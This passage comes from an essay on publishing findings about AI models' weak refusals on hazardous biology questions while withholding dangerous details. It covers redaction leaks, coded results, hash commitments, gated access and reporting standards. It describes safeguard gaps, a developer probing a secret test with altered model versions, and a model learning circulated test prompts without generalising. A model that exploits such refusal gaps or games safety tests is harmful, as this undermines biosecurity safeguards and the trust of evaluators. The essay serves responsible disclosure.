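The brief gives conflicting instructions about when to name a model. It recommends naming a model if the findings would not significantly increase biological risk, or if the model is already publicly available, so that outside experts can help reduce the danger. It also advises against naming any model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase the risk. These instructions will often conflict, because most models that an outside researcher can test are publicly available. The author can resolve the conflict by considering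 how many models have the gap, since naming models adds little risk when most of them share it. If only one highly capable model has the gap, the author should leave that model out or report it only as part of a group.

The Frontier Model Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. The details of a test that found no such ability are less dangerous to publish, and outsiders need them to check the claim. When a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

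This is reasonable for a single report, but readers can compare a series of reports to work out what was left out of one. Suppose a team publishes four studies in which models refused every question, and names all the agents each time. If its fifth study uses codes instead, readers can infer that a model failed to refuse. If the team is known to test the same agents every year, readers also know which agents the codes could stand for.

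A team can avoid this by choosing the format before it sees any results and using it whether the results are good or bad. If the format replaces agents' names with codes, good results become harder to check. That drawback isn't justified for famous agents, because naming them adds almost no hazard, so the team can print those results in full every time. For lesser-known agents, the team should use codes every time, since the shortlist alone could draw attention to them.

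### Hiding the subject, the questions or the results

Researchers who have published on refusals have withheld different parts of their findings. Marshall and colleagues print each model's overall refusal rate and a few complete prompts, but they replace the name of the theme where refusals were weak with a code and the note "anonymized for safety". They also use codes instead of theme names when they show how each theme's results changed on a second run. Organisations with a track record in AI safety research can request the data.

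This approach lets the public see how serious the gap is and which models have it. Ordinary readers cannot judge whether the hidden theme is as dangerous as SecureBio believes, so they have to trust the specialists who wrote and reviewed the prompts. That is reasonable to ask when a benchmark has 15 such specialists, but a lone author with one adviser would be asking for much more trust.

DeLeeuw restricted access to some questions instead. Of the 75 prompts in the main test, the 53 about harmless or dual-use biology are free to download. To get the other 22, which come closest to hazardous biology, people must sign an attestation on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. DeLeeuw also released the project under the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights and, in the version DeLeeuw chose, any use in weapons. Someone who breaks these terms could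 face a civil lawsuit, which ordinary open-source licences would not allow on those grounds.

These measures mainly affect honest users. Signing an attestation makes a careless researcher pause and creates a record of who claimed to be asking. But it doesn't verify anyone's identity or purpose, so it is weaker than gated access. Someone planning a mass poisoning also has little reason to fear a civil suit over a licence. The measures are proportionate for these prompts, which DeLeeuw wrote so that a lecturer could say them aloud in a university class. They would be too weak for a set of questions already known to draw dangerous answers.

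A stricter option is to withhold every prompt. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested ten commercial models with 200 prompts of their own and others from an existing benchmark. All five researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which has a commercial interest in AI security. They report that they told the affected developers before publication and are withholding the full prompt set and the code that disguised some of the prompts. They argue that describing their method openly is enough to keep the work reproducible.

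That is only partly true. Another team could follow the description and write 200 prompts of its own, but if it got different results, nobody would know whether that was because the models had changed or because the prompts were different. The statement about developers is also hard to use because it leaves out the dates and whether anyone fixed anything, which could have been included without revealing anything dangerous.

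Rahul Kumar's *BioCalibrate*, an unrelated hackathon report from April 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, takes nearly the opposite approach. Kumar gave eight models 338 queries, arranged in 169 pairs of one dangerous and one harmless query on the same topic. He reports that at least one model refused and another complied on 41 of the queries (12.1%). He withholds the table showing which model answered which query because it could serve as "a routing guide for adversaries".

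However, he releases all 338 queries and the code for running and scoring them, so anyone with access to the eight models can rebuild the table by having a program send about 2,700 requests. The rebuilt table would also be more current, since models change. Withholding the table keeps it away from casual readers and out of news stories, but hardly slows a determined person.

Kumar defends the release by arguing that every query comes from published sources and that the dataset's value for improving safety outweighs a small added risk. The first argument doesn't apply to the sorted results, and he seems to accept this, since he withheld them. The second is somewhat persuasive, because developers and other researchers can check his work without asking permission.

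The paired design allowed a compromise. He could have published the 169 harmless queries, which would let anyone measure whether a model refuses too much, and given the 169 dangerous ones to developers and established research groups. Outsiders could then have checked half of the work, and anyone rebuilding the table would have had to write the dangerous queries again.

Withholding a result helps only if the result is hard to reproduce from what the author did publish. Before withholding a table, an author should estimate how long reproducing it would take. If it would take only an afternoon, the author also has to withhold some of the details that make it so easy.

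### Withholding molecules and techniques

The same rule explains a well-known case from chemistry. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how a thought experiment for a security conference became a real computation. The researchers took a model normally used to help find medicines and used it to design toxic molecules. According to *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*, the model produced 40,000 candidates in six hours, including a known nerve agent and many new compounds. The team then shut down the experiment and kept the results "under lock and key", including what it knew about the dangerous compounds and the chemicals needed to make them.

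Urbina and colleagues still supported their main claim publicly by printing a chart of their model's predicted toxicity for its molecules, with the known nerve agent marked. Readers could see that many molecules were predicted to be more toxic than the nerve agent without learning what any of them was. An author with a refusal gap can do the same by plotting the model's refusal rate for each of 20 agents as an unlabelled dot. A cluster of dots near zero would show the gap.

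The team could not withhold the idea itself. A public demonstration that the approach works is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because a capable reader might repeat it. The researchers wrote that they had "still crossed a grey moral boundary". In *A different shade of grey*, Chris von Csefalvay (2022) replied that the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons was unreasonable, given how many such weapons already exist. If he is right, the withheld list was less dangerous than it sounded, but withholding it did very little harm to science, since no reader needed the structures to understand the warning.

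Repeating that experiment required a suitable model, toxicity data and people who knew how to use them, whereas anyone with an account and a list of questions can repeat a refusal test. Withholding the specific items therefore protects much less when the subject is a refusal gap, unless the author also withholds any details that would let a reader write the list.

Anthropic made a different selection in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that the company withheld the institutions, the countries and the specific biological techniques. But it named the viruses or groups of viruses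 that some of the scientists were studying and described the general aims of the research. For a wider set of activity, it gave only a total: about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

Leaving out the techniques protects the public, while not naming the scientists and institutions protects people who may have done nothing wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic said it could not "assert that they intended harm". *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Aaron Leong, 2026) says the company withheld the names because it was concerned that exposure could jeopardise legitimate research. A paper on a refusal gap seldom has to protect anyone's reputation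 except the developer's, which is a weaker reason to leave out details.

Naming the viruses is harder to assess. They were already well known to researchers, so naming them added less hazard than naming a lesser-known agent would. The names also made the cases concrete for governments and for other companies looking for similar activity, though Anthropic had already shared its findings with authorities and other developers where it thought appropriate.

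The news report *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) described the five cases without naming the agents, and still conveyed Anthropic's conclusion that research groups linked to states of concern routinely get around its access controls. This suggests that the public did not need the names. An author can test a draft by deleting every agent's name and checking whether the main conclusion still makes sense. If it does, the names are illustrations, and the author can replace them with a famous or invented agent.

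### How redaction fails

An author can leave out every dangerous name and still publish enough for readers to work out what those names are. In a hypothetical case, a research team tests a model on all 20 agents in a public list, and the model answers questions about three of them. The team wants to keep those three secret, so its paper names only the 17 that the model refuses to discuss. Anyone can compare those 17 names with the public list and identify the other three.

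When readers know which 20 agents were tested, each one named as refused leaves fewer candidates for the gaps, and naming all 17 identifies the other three. The team may have thought naming the 17 was cautious because the news about each was reassuring. If it had reported only that the model refused questions about 17 of the 20 agents, a reader picking one from the list at random would have had a 15% chance of finding a gap. If the 20 had come from a public list of 70, and the team had not revealed which ones it tested, the chance of picking one of those three would have fallen to about 4%.

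Leaving a number out of a table can fail in a similar way. Suppose another paper names all 20 agents, prints the refusal rate for 19 of them, and leaves the cell for agent C blank. The 19 printed rates average 92%, and the text gives an average of 88% for all 20. If the team asked the same number of questions about each agent, the missing rate must be 20 × 88 − 19 × 92 = 12%. Even if readers couldn't calculate the rate, the blank cell would be a concern because it draws attention to agent C.

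Descriptions can also identify the withheld agent when combined, even if each one alone fits several agents. An author may feel safe writing that the agent is a toxin, that it comes from a certain kind of organism, and that governments began to regulate it in a certain year. In a third invented example, 25 of the 70 agents on a list are toxins, 6 of those toxins come from that kind of organism, and only one of the 6 was added to the list in that year. Authors tend to add such details one at a time, often because a reviewer has asked for more context, and nobody counts how many agents still fit.

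Details can also leak from outside the main text. A black box drawn over a word in a document may leave the word underneath, where a reader can copy it. A spreadsheet may have a hidden column. A public code repository normally keeps its earlier versions, so a deleted file of agent names remains available in them. A reference list may include three papers about one obscure toxin that the article never mentions. Slides from a talk may show an earlier version of a chart with its labels.

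Readers can also identify a withheld agent by combining separate publications. If the researchers withhold the agent's name but the developer later announces new protections against a particular toxin, readers may connect the two. The same can happen when a team publishes a list of agents in one paper and coded results for the same agents in the next. An author therefore has to consider everything the team and its partners have already released.

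### Testing the redaction before release

Researchers have trouble finding these leaks in their own papers because they already know the withheld names and cannot tell which details would reveal them. Before release, a colleague from outside the team should try to recover the names from everything the team intends to publish.

The colleague needs the paper, the supplement, the data, the code with its history, the slides and any press release. They should also have what an outsider could find, including public lists of agents and the team's earlier papers. They need to know enough biology to make intelligent guesses, and the team has to trust them, because they will learn the names if they succeed. It is best to tell them only that something has been withheld, not what kind of detail gave the team the most trouble.

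After a fixed period, such as one working day, the colleague writes down their ranked guesses, their confidence in each, and the details that led to it. The reasons matter even when the guesses are wrong. If the colleague has narrowed 70 agents to 5, they have found a serious leak even if their first choice is not among the withheld names, because an attacker could ask the model about all five.

The team can then compare the colleague's guesses with chance. If it withheld 3 of 20 names and the colleague guesses three, the probability of getting at least two right at random is about 4.6% (52 of the 1,140 possible sets of three). Two correct guesses would therefore be strong evidence that something in the package points to the names, but the colleague could also have guessed well from general knowledge. The team can check this by asking someone else with similar training to guess without seeing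 the package. If that person does equally well, the paper has added little, and the list of tested agents may be too short to hide the withheld names.

Someone also has to check whether withheld details can be recovered mechanically, such as by selecting the text under black boxes, opening every hidden column or searching old versions of the code for each withheld name. A member of the team should do the code search because it requires knowing the names. The team can use a language model to help look for clues spread over several documents, because an attacker might do the same. The model should run on the team's own computer so that no other company receives the unpublished package.

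If the colleague works out the agent's name, the team should remove the details that led to it, or move to a coarser level of description, and then repeat the check with a different person, because the first now knows the answer. If the colleague can't name the agent, the team has some reassurance but not proof, since a paper may have thousands of readers over many years, and some will have more time and knowledge than the colleague did. If the colleague came close, the team therefore has good reason to remove more.

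The check is for an author's own work before publication, when a leak can still be fixed. Running it on someone else's published paper and announcing the result would finish the attacker's work. A reader who notices such a leak by accident should tell the authors privately.

### Wording the redaction

Readers should be able to see that something is missing. If an author deletes three agents and reports the rest as the whole study, the results are misleading, and anyone who discovers the omission has reason to doubt everything else. But a dramatic notice can draw attention to the missing details. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression makes information look valuable, and this applies to phrases such as "too dangerous to print" and to remarks about how shockingly easy the answers were to get.

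A plain statement needs to cover what the authors removed, why they removed it and who has seen it. In an invented paper, it might read:

> We tested 20 agents from public lists of regulated pathogens and toxins. We do not name them and report their results only as a group, because the names could help someone choose an agent. The developers of the affected models received the names, questions and results on 4 May. Two outside specialists read the full results and agreed that the agents are comparably dangerous. We do not plan to publish the names even after the models are fixed.

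The first two sentences describe the kind of material that is missing but not its properties. "Agents" is safer than "marine toxins", and most readers lose nothing from the vaguer term. Printing the number 20 is safe here because the authors chose the 20 agents from longer lists and have not revealed which ones. If the public lists had contained only 20 agents and the paper had named 17 of them, readers could have used the number to work out the other three.

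The reason for withholding a detail should be specific enough for a reader to disagree with it. Readers can tell from BioTIER's note on its weak theme, "anonymized for safety", that the authors left out the name on purpose, which is enough for a label in a paragraph. A fuller statement should explain how the detail could cause harm and separate safety from other motives. Authors sometimes withhold prompts to stop developers from training on them, or data because a company owns it. These can be good reasons, but readers will weigh them differently from safety, and describing a commercial secret as a safety measure makes real safety redactions harder to believe.

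Who has seen the material is the easiest detail to leave vague. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and public health expert, reviewed Anthropic's report before publication. Naming an outside reader adds credibility, but readers can't tell from that description whether she saw the withheld techniques or only the published text. Similarly, the journal that published Urbina and colleagues' paper names two peer reviewers, but this doesn't establish that either saw the molecules. An author should state exactly what each outside reader received and was asked to judge.

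Authors should be equally precise about how developers responded. "We informed the developers" could mean that someone sent an unanswered email the night before publication. Readers learn far more if authors give the date they informed the developer and report whether it replied and whether a retest found the gap closed. These details give an attacker little help with a hosted model that has been repaired. If the gap is still open in a highly capable model, authors can give the dates without naming the developer that has yet to act.

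## Keeping the result checkable when details are withheld

Even when an author says what a paper leaves out, readers have to decide whether to believe the rest. They may doubt that the author ran the test as described, that the scoring was fair, that the gap in refusals is real, or that it extends beyond the agents in the study. The author can settle some of these doubts without naming the agents. For the others, one or two trusted people can look at the names on everyone's behalf.

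| What a reader may ask | What the author can publish | What a trusted checker needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Did the author run the test? | The model version, dates, settings, and number of questions and runs | Session records, which the developer can compare with its own |
| Was the scoring fair? | The scoring rules, and how often the judges agreed | A sample of the answers, most of which will mention an agent |
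| Is the gap real? | Refusal counts for both groups of agents, with a margin of error | The names and questions |
| Does it generalise? | The number of agents, with a coded result for each | The rule for choosing agents, but not the names |

Readers need the names most when judging whether the gap in refusals is real, because someone who sees only "agent 17" cannot tell whether it is a deadly toxin or a minor nuisance. But another team does not need them to test whether the result generalises. It can pick its own agents by the same selection rule, and finding a similar gap would be better evidence than repeating the original questions. The author should send the rule privately, because a precise rule might let readers reconstruct the list of agents.

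### What readers can work out from coded results

Suppose a tester asks a model 50 dangerous questions about well-known agents and 50 about lesser-known ones (all numbers here are invented). The model refuses 46 (92%) of the questions about well-known agents and 31 (62%) of those about lesser-known ones, a gap of 30 percentage points.

A different set of 100 similar questions would have given a slightly different gap. Anyone can use the published counts to calculate the standard error, the usual measure of this uncertainty. It is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 50 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 50), or about 7.9 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 15 to 45 points.

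The calculation assumes that each question is a separate piece of evidence. But a model that fails to recognise one agent as dangerous will probably answer most questions about it, so ten questions about that agent tell us less than ten questions about ten agents. The author should therefore publish the count for each agent under a code. Here each group has five agents, with ten questions about each:

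| Group | Questions refused, out of 10 for each agent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known agents | 10, 10, 9, 9, 8 | 46 of 50 |
| Lesser-known agents | 10, 9, 8, 3, 1 | 31 of 50 |

The model handles three of the lesser-known agents about as well as the famous ones, and nearly all of the gap comes from the other two. Treating each agent as one data point leaves 5 per group instead of 50 and widens the 95% interval to roughly −20 to 80 points. The results are therefore good evidence of a gap for those two agents but almost no evidence about lesser-known agents in general. Readers who saw only the totals could easily conclude that the gap applies to lesser-known agents as a whole.

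Readers also need some assurance that the two groups of questions were equally dangerous. The author can ask an outside specialist to rate the danger of all 100 questions from 1 to 5 without knowing which ones the model refused, and then publish only each group's average, without naming the agents. If the averages are 4.2 and 4.1, a difference in danger doesn't explain the gap in refusals. If the lesser-known group averages 2.8, the model may be right to answer more of those questions.

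Harmless questions help to test whether a model refuses more questions about famous agents partly because it is too cautious about them. If it answers 49 of 50 harmless questions about the lesser-known agents but only 20 of 50 about the famous ones, it may be refusing many questions just because they mention a famous name. That would explain part of the gap in refusals between the two groups.

### Reporting standards

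AI developers face a similar problem when they publish tests of what their own models can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a 28-item checklist for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The items cover the threat a test concerns, how the developer built and scored the test, how it set up the model, how the model performed, what the result is compared with, and what the developer concluded. Each item earns zero, half a point or one point.

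Under the checklist, a developer should publish at least one example question with an answer, but can black out large parts to hide hazardous details as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. For full credit, the developer must also say whether the example is typical of the test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented question about modifying a pathogen. They hide the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but give the approximate length of the hidden passages and place the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

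If the developer can't safely publish an item, it can give the details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party without losing points. The checklist marks some items as especially likely to need this treatment, but a developer may do the same with any other detail it reasonably believes should not be public, which could include a lesser-known agent's name. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which applies the checklist to three developers' reports, several companies already share many details of their tests with outside bodies. A lone researcher may find it harder to get an institute's attention.

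An author can use most of the checklist for a refusal gap, with some changes. Capability tests often measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, but a refusal test measures the safeguards themselves, so the author must state exactly which ones were on. Under the checklist, developers also compare the model's scores with human scores or explain why they chose another comparison. Human scores make no sense for refusals, so the author can use the well-known agents as the comparison instead. Developers must also state what result would have shown the conclusion to be wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. The author can meet both requirements with a plan that sets the threshold for a gap before testing begins.

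A full score means only that the report is complete. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if the test behind it is badly flawed, and that nobody should use the score to judge whether a model is safe. A statement from an institute calls for the same caution, because the institute may have received the names without checking whether the agents are dangerous.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in June 2026, deals directly with safeguards and makes seven recommendations. It has not been formally peer reviewed. Luca Righetti is an author of both this report and STREAM, so their agreement is not independent support for the approach.

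GovAI recommends that developers report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, including results for each category of biological risk and how often models refuse harmless questions. Readers could then compare a tester's claim with figures from a test the tester did not design. If the shared benchmark also showed weak refusals for toxins, a claimed gap in refusals for lesser-known toxins would be more believable, even with the names withheld.

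Reporting results by category could also reveal a gap in refusals if the categories are narrow, so BioTIER identifies its weakest theme only by a code. Developers could publish results for broad categories, such as viruses and toxins, and give the results for narrower themes to an independent party under STREAM's rule.

GovAI wants separate results for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. An author who reports a gap should likewise name the platform they tested. Otherwise a sceptic might repeat the test on another platform, get refusals, and wrongly conclude that the author made a mistake.

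### Who may see the withheld material

A good report withholds some evidence, and someone has to decide who may see it. Under gated access, only people whose identity and purpose have been checked receive it.

SecureBio handles requests for BioTIER itself. Organisations with a track record in AI safety research can ask for the study's data, and those that want to test models can apply for the benchmark. This arrangement is simple and inexpensive to run, but it lets SecureBio decide who may check its work. Requiring a track record also excludes some people who could criticise the work usefully. A toxicologist who has never worked on AI may be the best person to judge whether an agent is as dangerous as the benchmark assumes. Graduate students, journalists and new organisations will also have trouble qualifying.

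Marshall and colleagues report that Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving funded BioTIER, and that several AI firms helped offset its development costs. They state that the funders had no part in the prompts, the method or the analysis, and did not review the paper before submission. They don't name the firms, so readers cannot compare the list of funders with the ranking of models. Naming the firms would have revealed nothing about the weak theme.

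Sharing the prompts with more organisations makes them less useful for later tests, because a developer might train on them, deliberately or by accident. SecureBio therefore kept a held-out set of prompts that it does not circulate. If a model refused, say, 97% of the circulated prompts but only 70% of comparable held-out ones, the difference would suggest that it had learned the circulated prompts without learning to recognise the danger more generally.

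Researchers can publish their method while withholding the questions. BioTIER runs each prompt ten times, following a practice from the Virology Capabilities Test. That earlier benchmark, by some of the same researchers, measures how well models help with problems in virology experiments. Other testers can adopt the practice without seeing either set of questions.

Researchers on a Microsoft-led study, published by Wittmann and others in *Science* in October 2025, do not decide who gets access to its withheld details. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that AI protein design tools could rewrite proteins of concern to get past DNA synthesis companies' screening software. The researchers worked confidentially with those companies and others on a fix, and delayed publication until the fix was widely used. They then asked government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts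 how much to publish. Some wanted everything released so that others could reproduce and build on the work, while others urged restraint.

The compromise was to give the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that is tailored to what they will receive and includes a promise not to disclose it. The arrangement also provides for releasing material when the risk subsides, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can no longer do the job.

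Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to cover the programme's costs permanently, so the programme does not depend on applicants being able to pay or on the researchers winning another grant. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

This arrangement serves sceptical readers better than asking the authors, because the authors cannot turn down a critic. But it still favours people with a recognised institution behind them, and Microsoft's description includes no appeal for anyone the committee rejects. The promise of non-disclosure could also prevent a checker from reporting that the original result is wrong. An author setting up a similar arrangement should therefore put in writing that checkers may say so publicly and explain why in general terms.

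Few authors who find a refusal gap can afford an endowment. But they have little to store, perhaps a table of agents, a hundred questions and a sample of answers, so an existing organisation might keep the material for a small fee. The author should ask an organisation to do this before the paper comes out, and should agree with it on who will answer requests in five years' time, because nobody could get the evidence if requests went to an email address that no one reads.

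### Fixing the evidence with a commitment

Someone who receives the file a year later may wonder whether the author has changed it, perhaps by replacing a harmless agent with a more dangerous one. The author can guard against this by publishing a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes a secret now and lets the author prove later what the secret was.

The value comes from a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The calculation is easy to do but impractical to reverse, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same result under a good modern function. An author would proceed as follows:

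1. Write a file containing the agents' names, the questions, the refusal counts and the date.
2. Have a computer generate a random number of 128 binary digits, called a salt, and add it to the file.
3. Run the file through a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which gives a value 64 characters long.
4. Print that value in the paper, and store the exact file securely.
5. Later, give the file to a checker, who repeats the third step and compares the result with the printed value.

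If the author has changed even one character, the values won't match. An author who loses the original file, or lets a word processor alter its formatting, can no longer prove what the original said.

Without the salt, a reader could work out the names from the commitment. Suppose an author hashes only three names, in alphabetical order, from a public list of 100. There are 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 possible sets of three. A laptop can hash them all in about a second, and the set whose hash matches the printed value contains the names.

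With a random 128-bit salt, an attacker would have to guess the salt as well as the names. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all. This protection depends on keeping the salt secret. Websites can store the salt beside each hashed password, but an author who printed the salt in the paper would reduce the attacker's work to 161,700 guesses again.

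A matching value proves only that the author had the file by the time the paper appeared and has not changed it since. Anyone can commit to invented results, so a match does not prove that the author ran the test, that the counts are true or that the agents are dangerous. An author could also publish several commitments and later open only the most convenient one, or claim to have lost a file that had become embarrassing. Printing a single value in the paper, describing what it covers, and giving a sealed copy of the file to a third party mostly prevents both problems.

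The author should show the file privately to the checker, who can then announce that the values match. Publishing the file would prove the same thing to everyone, but it would also reveal the agents' names. If different checkers need to see different agents, the author can make a separate commitment for each agent, with its own salt, so that opening one doesn't reveal the others.

A commitment is even more useful if made before testing begins. An author who commits to the list of agents and the threshold for calling something a gap can later show a checker that neither was chosen to suit the results. Without that proof, a checker who sees five lesser-known agents cannot tell whether the author tested 50 and kept the five that drew the most alarming answers.

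### Scoring a model without revealing the answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) uses hash functions to let anyone test a model's dangerous knowledge without revealing the correct answers. Several experts write questions with short, exact answers and hash each answer, using the question as the salt. An auditor then sends each question to the other experts, who hash their own answers in the same way. Without having to see the correct answers, the auditor keeps only the questions that enough experts answered and on which their hashes agree, and publishes those questions with the hashes. A developer can then hash its model's answers and count the matches.

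Publishing test questions with hashed answers works poorly for documenting a refusal gap, where a model fails to refuse questions about a dangerous agent. The agent's name would usually appear in the questions, which are public. A refusal and a wrong answer also look the same, since neither matches the hash. The method could instead help measure whether a model's answers are accurate, because testers could score them without circulating a dangerous answer key. But it only works for answers with one exact wording, such as the standard name of a chemical, and can't score a page of instructions.

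Guessing is also a greater danger here because the salt is public. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary computer. If the answer is one of 100 agents, an attacker can try them all in about 100 minutes. If it is a set of three of those agents, trying all 161,700 combinations would take about 112 days on one core, or a little over a day on 100 cores. An attacker could shorten the search by using a language model to rank the likeliest answers first. Bricman therefore advises using obscure answers, but few agents could plausibly cause serious harm.

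Secure hardware can also hide the test questions from the model's developer. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading its contents, and can produce a signed record of which program ran. A tester would load encrypted questions, the developer would load its model, and a scoring program that both had inspected would release only the totals. The tester would not get a copy of the model, and the signed record would give readers evidence that the published totals came from the agreed program.

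The developer has to cooperate, and everyone has to trust the maker of the processor. Researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware before, so using it reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it. Repeated tests can also leak information. Bricman warns of this in a related scheme, where someone who changes one answer and sees the total fall learns that the earlier answer was correct. Here, a developer could submit a version of its model that always refuses questions naming agent C. If the number of refusals rose, the developer would learn that C is in the test. The agreement should therefore limit how many versions the developer can submit.

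None of this is necessary for an open-weight model, because a checker can download it and run the test on a private computer. With any model, someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether the agents are comparably dangerous, because no cryptographic method can make that judgment.

### When nobody outside can check an alarming claim

The more dangerous an author says an agent is, the stronger the case for withholding the evidence. The most alarming claims may therefore receive the least scrutiny, and a weak study can look responsible because it omits details. McCaslin and colleagues describe companies in other industries that used flawed or selective evidence to make their products seem safe, including Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests. Someone reporting a refusal gap may instead be tempted to exaggerate the danger, and withholding the evidence makes either kind of error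 harder to find.

Lewis and colleagues describe a botulinum case that shows what can go wrong when details are withheld. Researchers from the California Department of Public Health found a toxin in bacteria from an infant with botulism, and it seemed to resist existing antitoxins. After consulting several federal agencies about withholding the toxin's genetic sequence, they announced the finding in 2013 without it. They called the toxin type H, which would have been the first new type in more than 40 years.

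Later work contradicted the most worrying part of the claim. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reported in June 2015 that scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin had tested the toxin in mice and nerve cells and found that an existing licensed antitoxin completely blocked it. The toxin was a hybrid, with parts resembling the known types A and F. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, suggested that the Californian team had used an older antitoxin that may have lost strength, though she called this a guess.

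The order of events suggests that late sharing of the bacteria delayed the correction more than withholding the sequence did, although Lewis and colleagues point to the withheld sequence. Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reports that the CDC waited two years for the strain. Since the studies were complete by December 2014, the wait must have begun before the 2013 paper appeared, so leaving the sequence out of that paper cannot explain all of it. Before the sequence became public that December, the CDC also had preliminary evidence that the antitoxin worked, and Maslanka said this evidence made her group consider the sequence less risky to release.

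The missing sequence probably also slowed the work. Robert Tauxe of the CDC compared the toxin to a Swiss Army knife, with a cutting part like type F's and a handle like type A's. The immune system recognises the handle. A specialist with the sequence could therefore have suspected much earlier that antitoxin against type A would work, although confirming it would still have required the toxin. Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, argued that sharing the sequence confidentially would have greatly helped other teams. Scientists eventually had to determine the sequence again.

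According to the health reporter Helen Branswell, the virologist Ron Fouchier also argued at the time that other laboratories would be unable to recognise the new strain from what the papers contained. He would have waited until an antitoxin was ready and then published everything at once.

The toxin was still disputed after the correction, but the dispute became useful once both sides could test the same material. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2016), in *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin*, report that existing antitoxins neutralise the toxin only at a ratio of at least 1,190 to 1. The group, which included some of the toxin's discoverers, still called it type H and wanted stronger antitoxins. Their result is compatible with the CDC's finding that a large enough dose works, but it gives more reason for concern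 than the headlines did.

Keeping the sequence from the public may well have been reasonable, but failing to get the bacteria and the sequence quickly to qualified people outside the original team was an avoidable mistake. Keim proposed in 2015 that a "non-conflicted third party" could hold such data, or that researchers could agree in advance on a release date, so that nobody could use secrecy to hold back competitors. The IBBIS arrangement follows the first suggestion. A fixed release date would not suit agent C's name, because the name stays hazardous.

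An independent body can answer much of the objection by rerunning the refusal test, which is far easier than testing a toxin. Asking 100 questions five times each takes only 500 automated requests. A specialist who spent five minutes judging the danger of each question would finish in a little over eight hours. The body should also write some new questions about the same agents, in case the result depends on the author's wording. It should rescore a sample of the original answers too, in case the model has changed since the first test.

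When a body reviews the withheld details, readers have to trust it as well as the author. This helps only if the body has no stake in the result and has agreed beforehand to publish its verdict whatever it finds. An author who can try three reviewers and mention only the favourable one gains very little credibility. The author should therefore name the body in the paper, say who paid it, and report any earlier reviews.

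The body can give a specific verdict without naming the agents. In the invented example, it might report that it reproduced the gap to within 5 points but considered one of the two weakly protected agents much less dangerous than the author had claimed. Readers would learn that the gap depends on a single agent, which they could not tell from the coded counts. If no suitable body will take on the work, the author can still publish the counts and the commitment, but should describe the gap as unconfirmed in both the abstract and the limitations section.

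## Who should decide, and what the law asks

An outside body can confirm that a gap exists, but someone still has to decide whether the public should learn the agent's name. By default the finder decides, because anyone can post a paper online. This is risky even if the finder is careful and well-meaning, because other teams may have the same finding, and the name becomes public as soon as one of them misjudges the danger.

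### Why the most optimistic team decides

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want the common good, but each estimates the action's value with some random error. A harmful action goes ahead if even one person overestimates its value enough to act, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate in the group, not the average.

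If each of N teams has a chance p of wrongly judging publication to be safe, and their errors are independent, then:

*chance that at least one team publishes = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

Suppose ten teams know that a model answers questions about agent C, and that naming C would do more harm than good. Each team has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With the same error rate per team, it would be 41% for five teams and 88% for twenty.

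The formula overstates the risk when teams make the same mistakes, as they may if they read the same papers and consult the same specialists. If all ten were always right or wrong together, the risk would stay at 10%. Attackers can probably also find a gap that ten teams have found, which reduces the harm of publishing it. But a team seldom knows how many others have the same result, and it may be wrong to assume it is the only one.

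Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy. It may be too soon to say whether they were wrong, but their decision overrode the decisions of all four governments.

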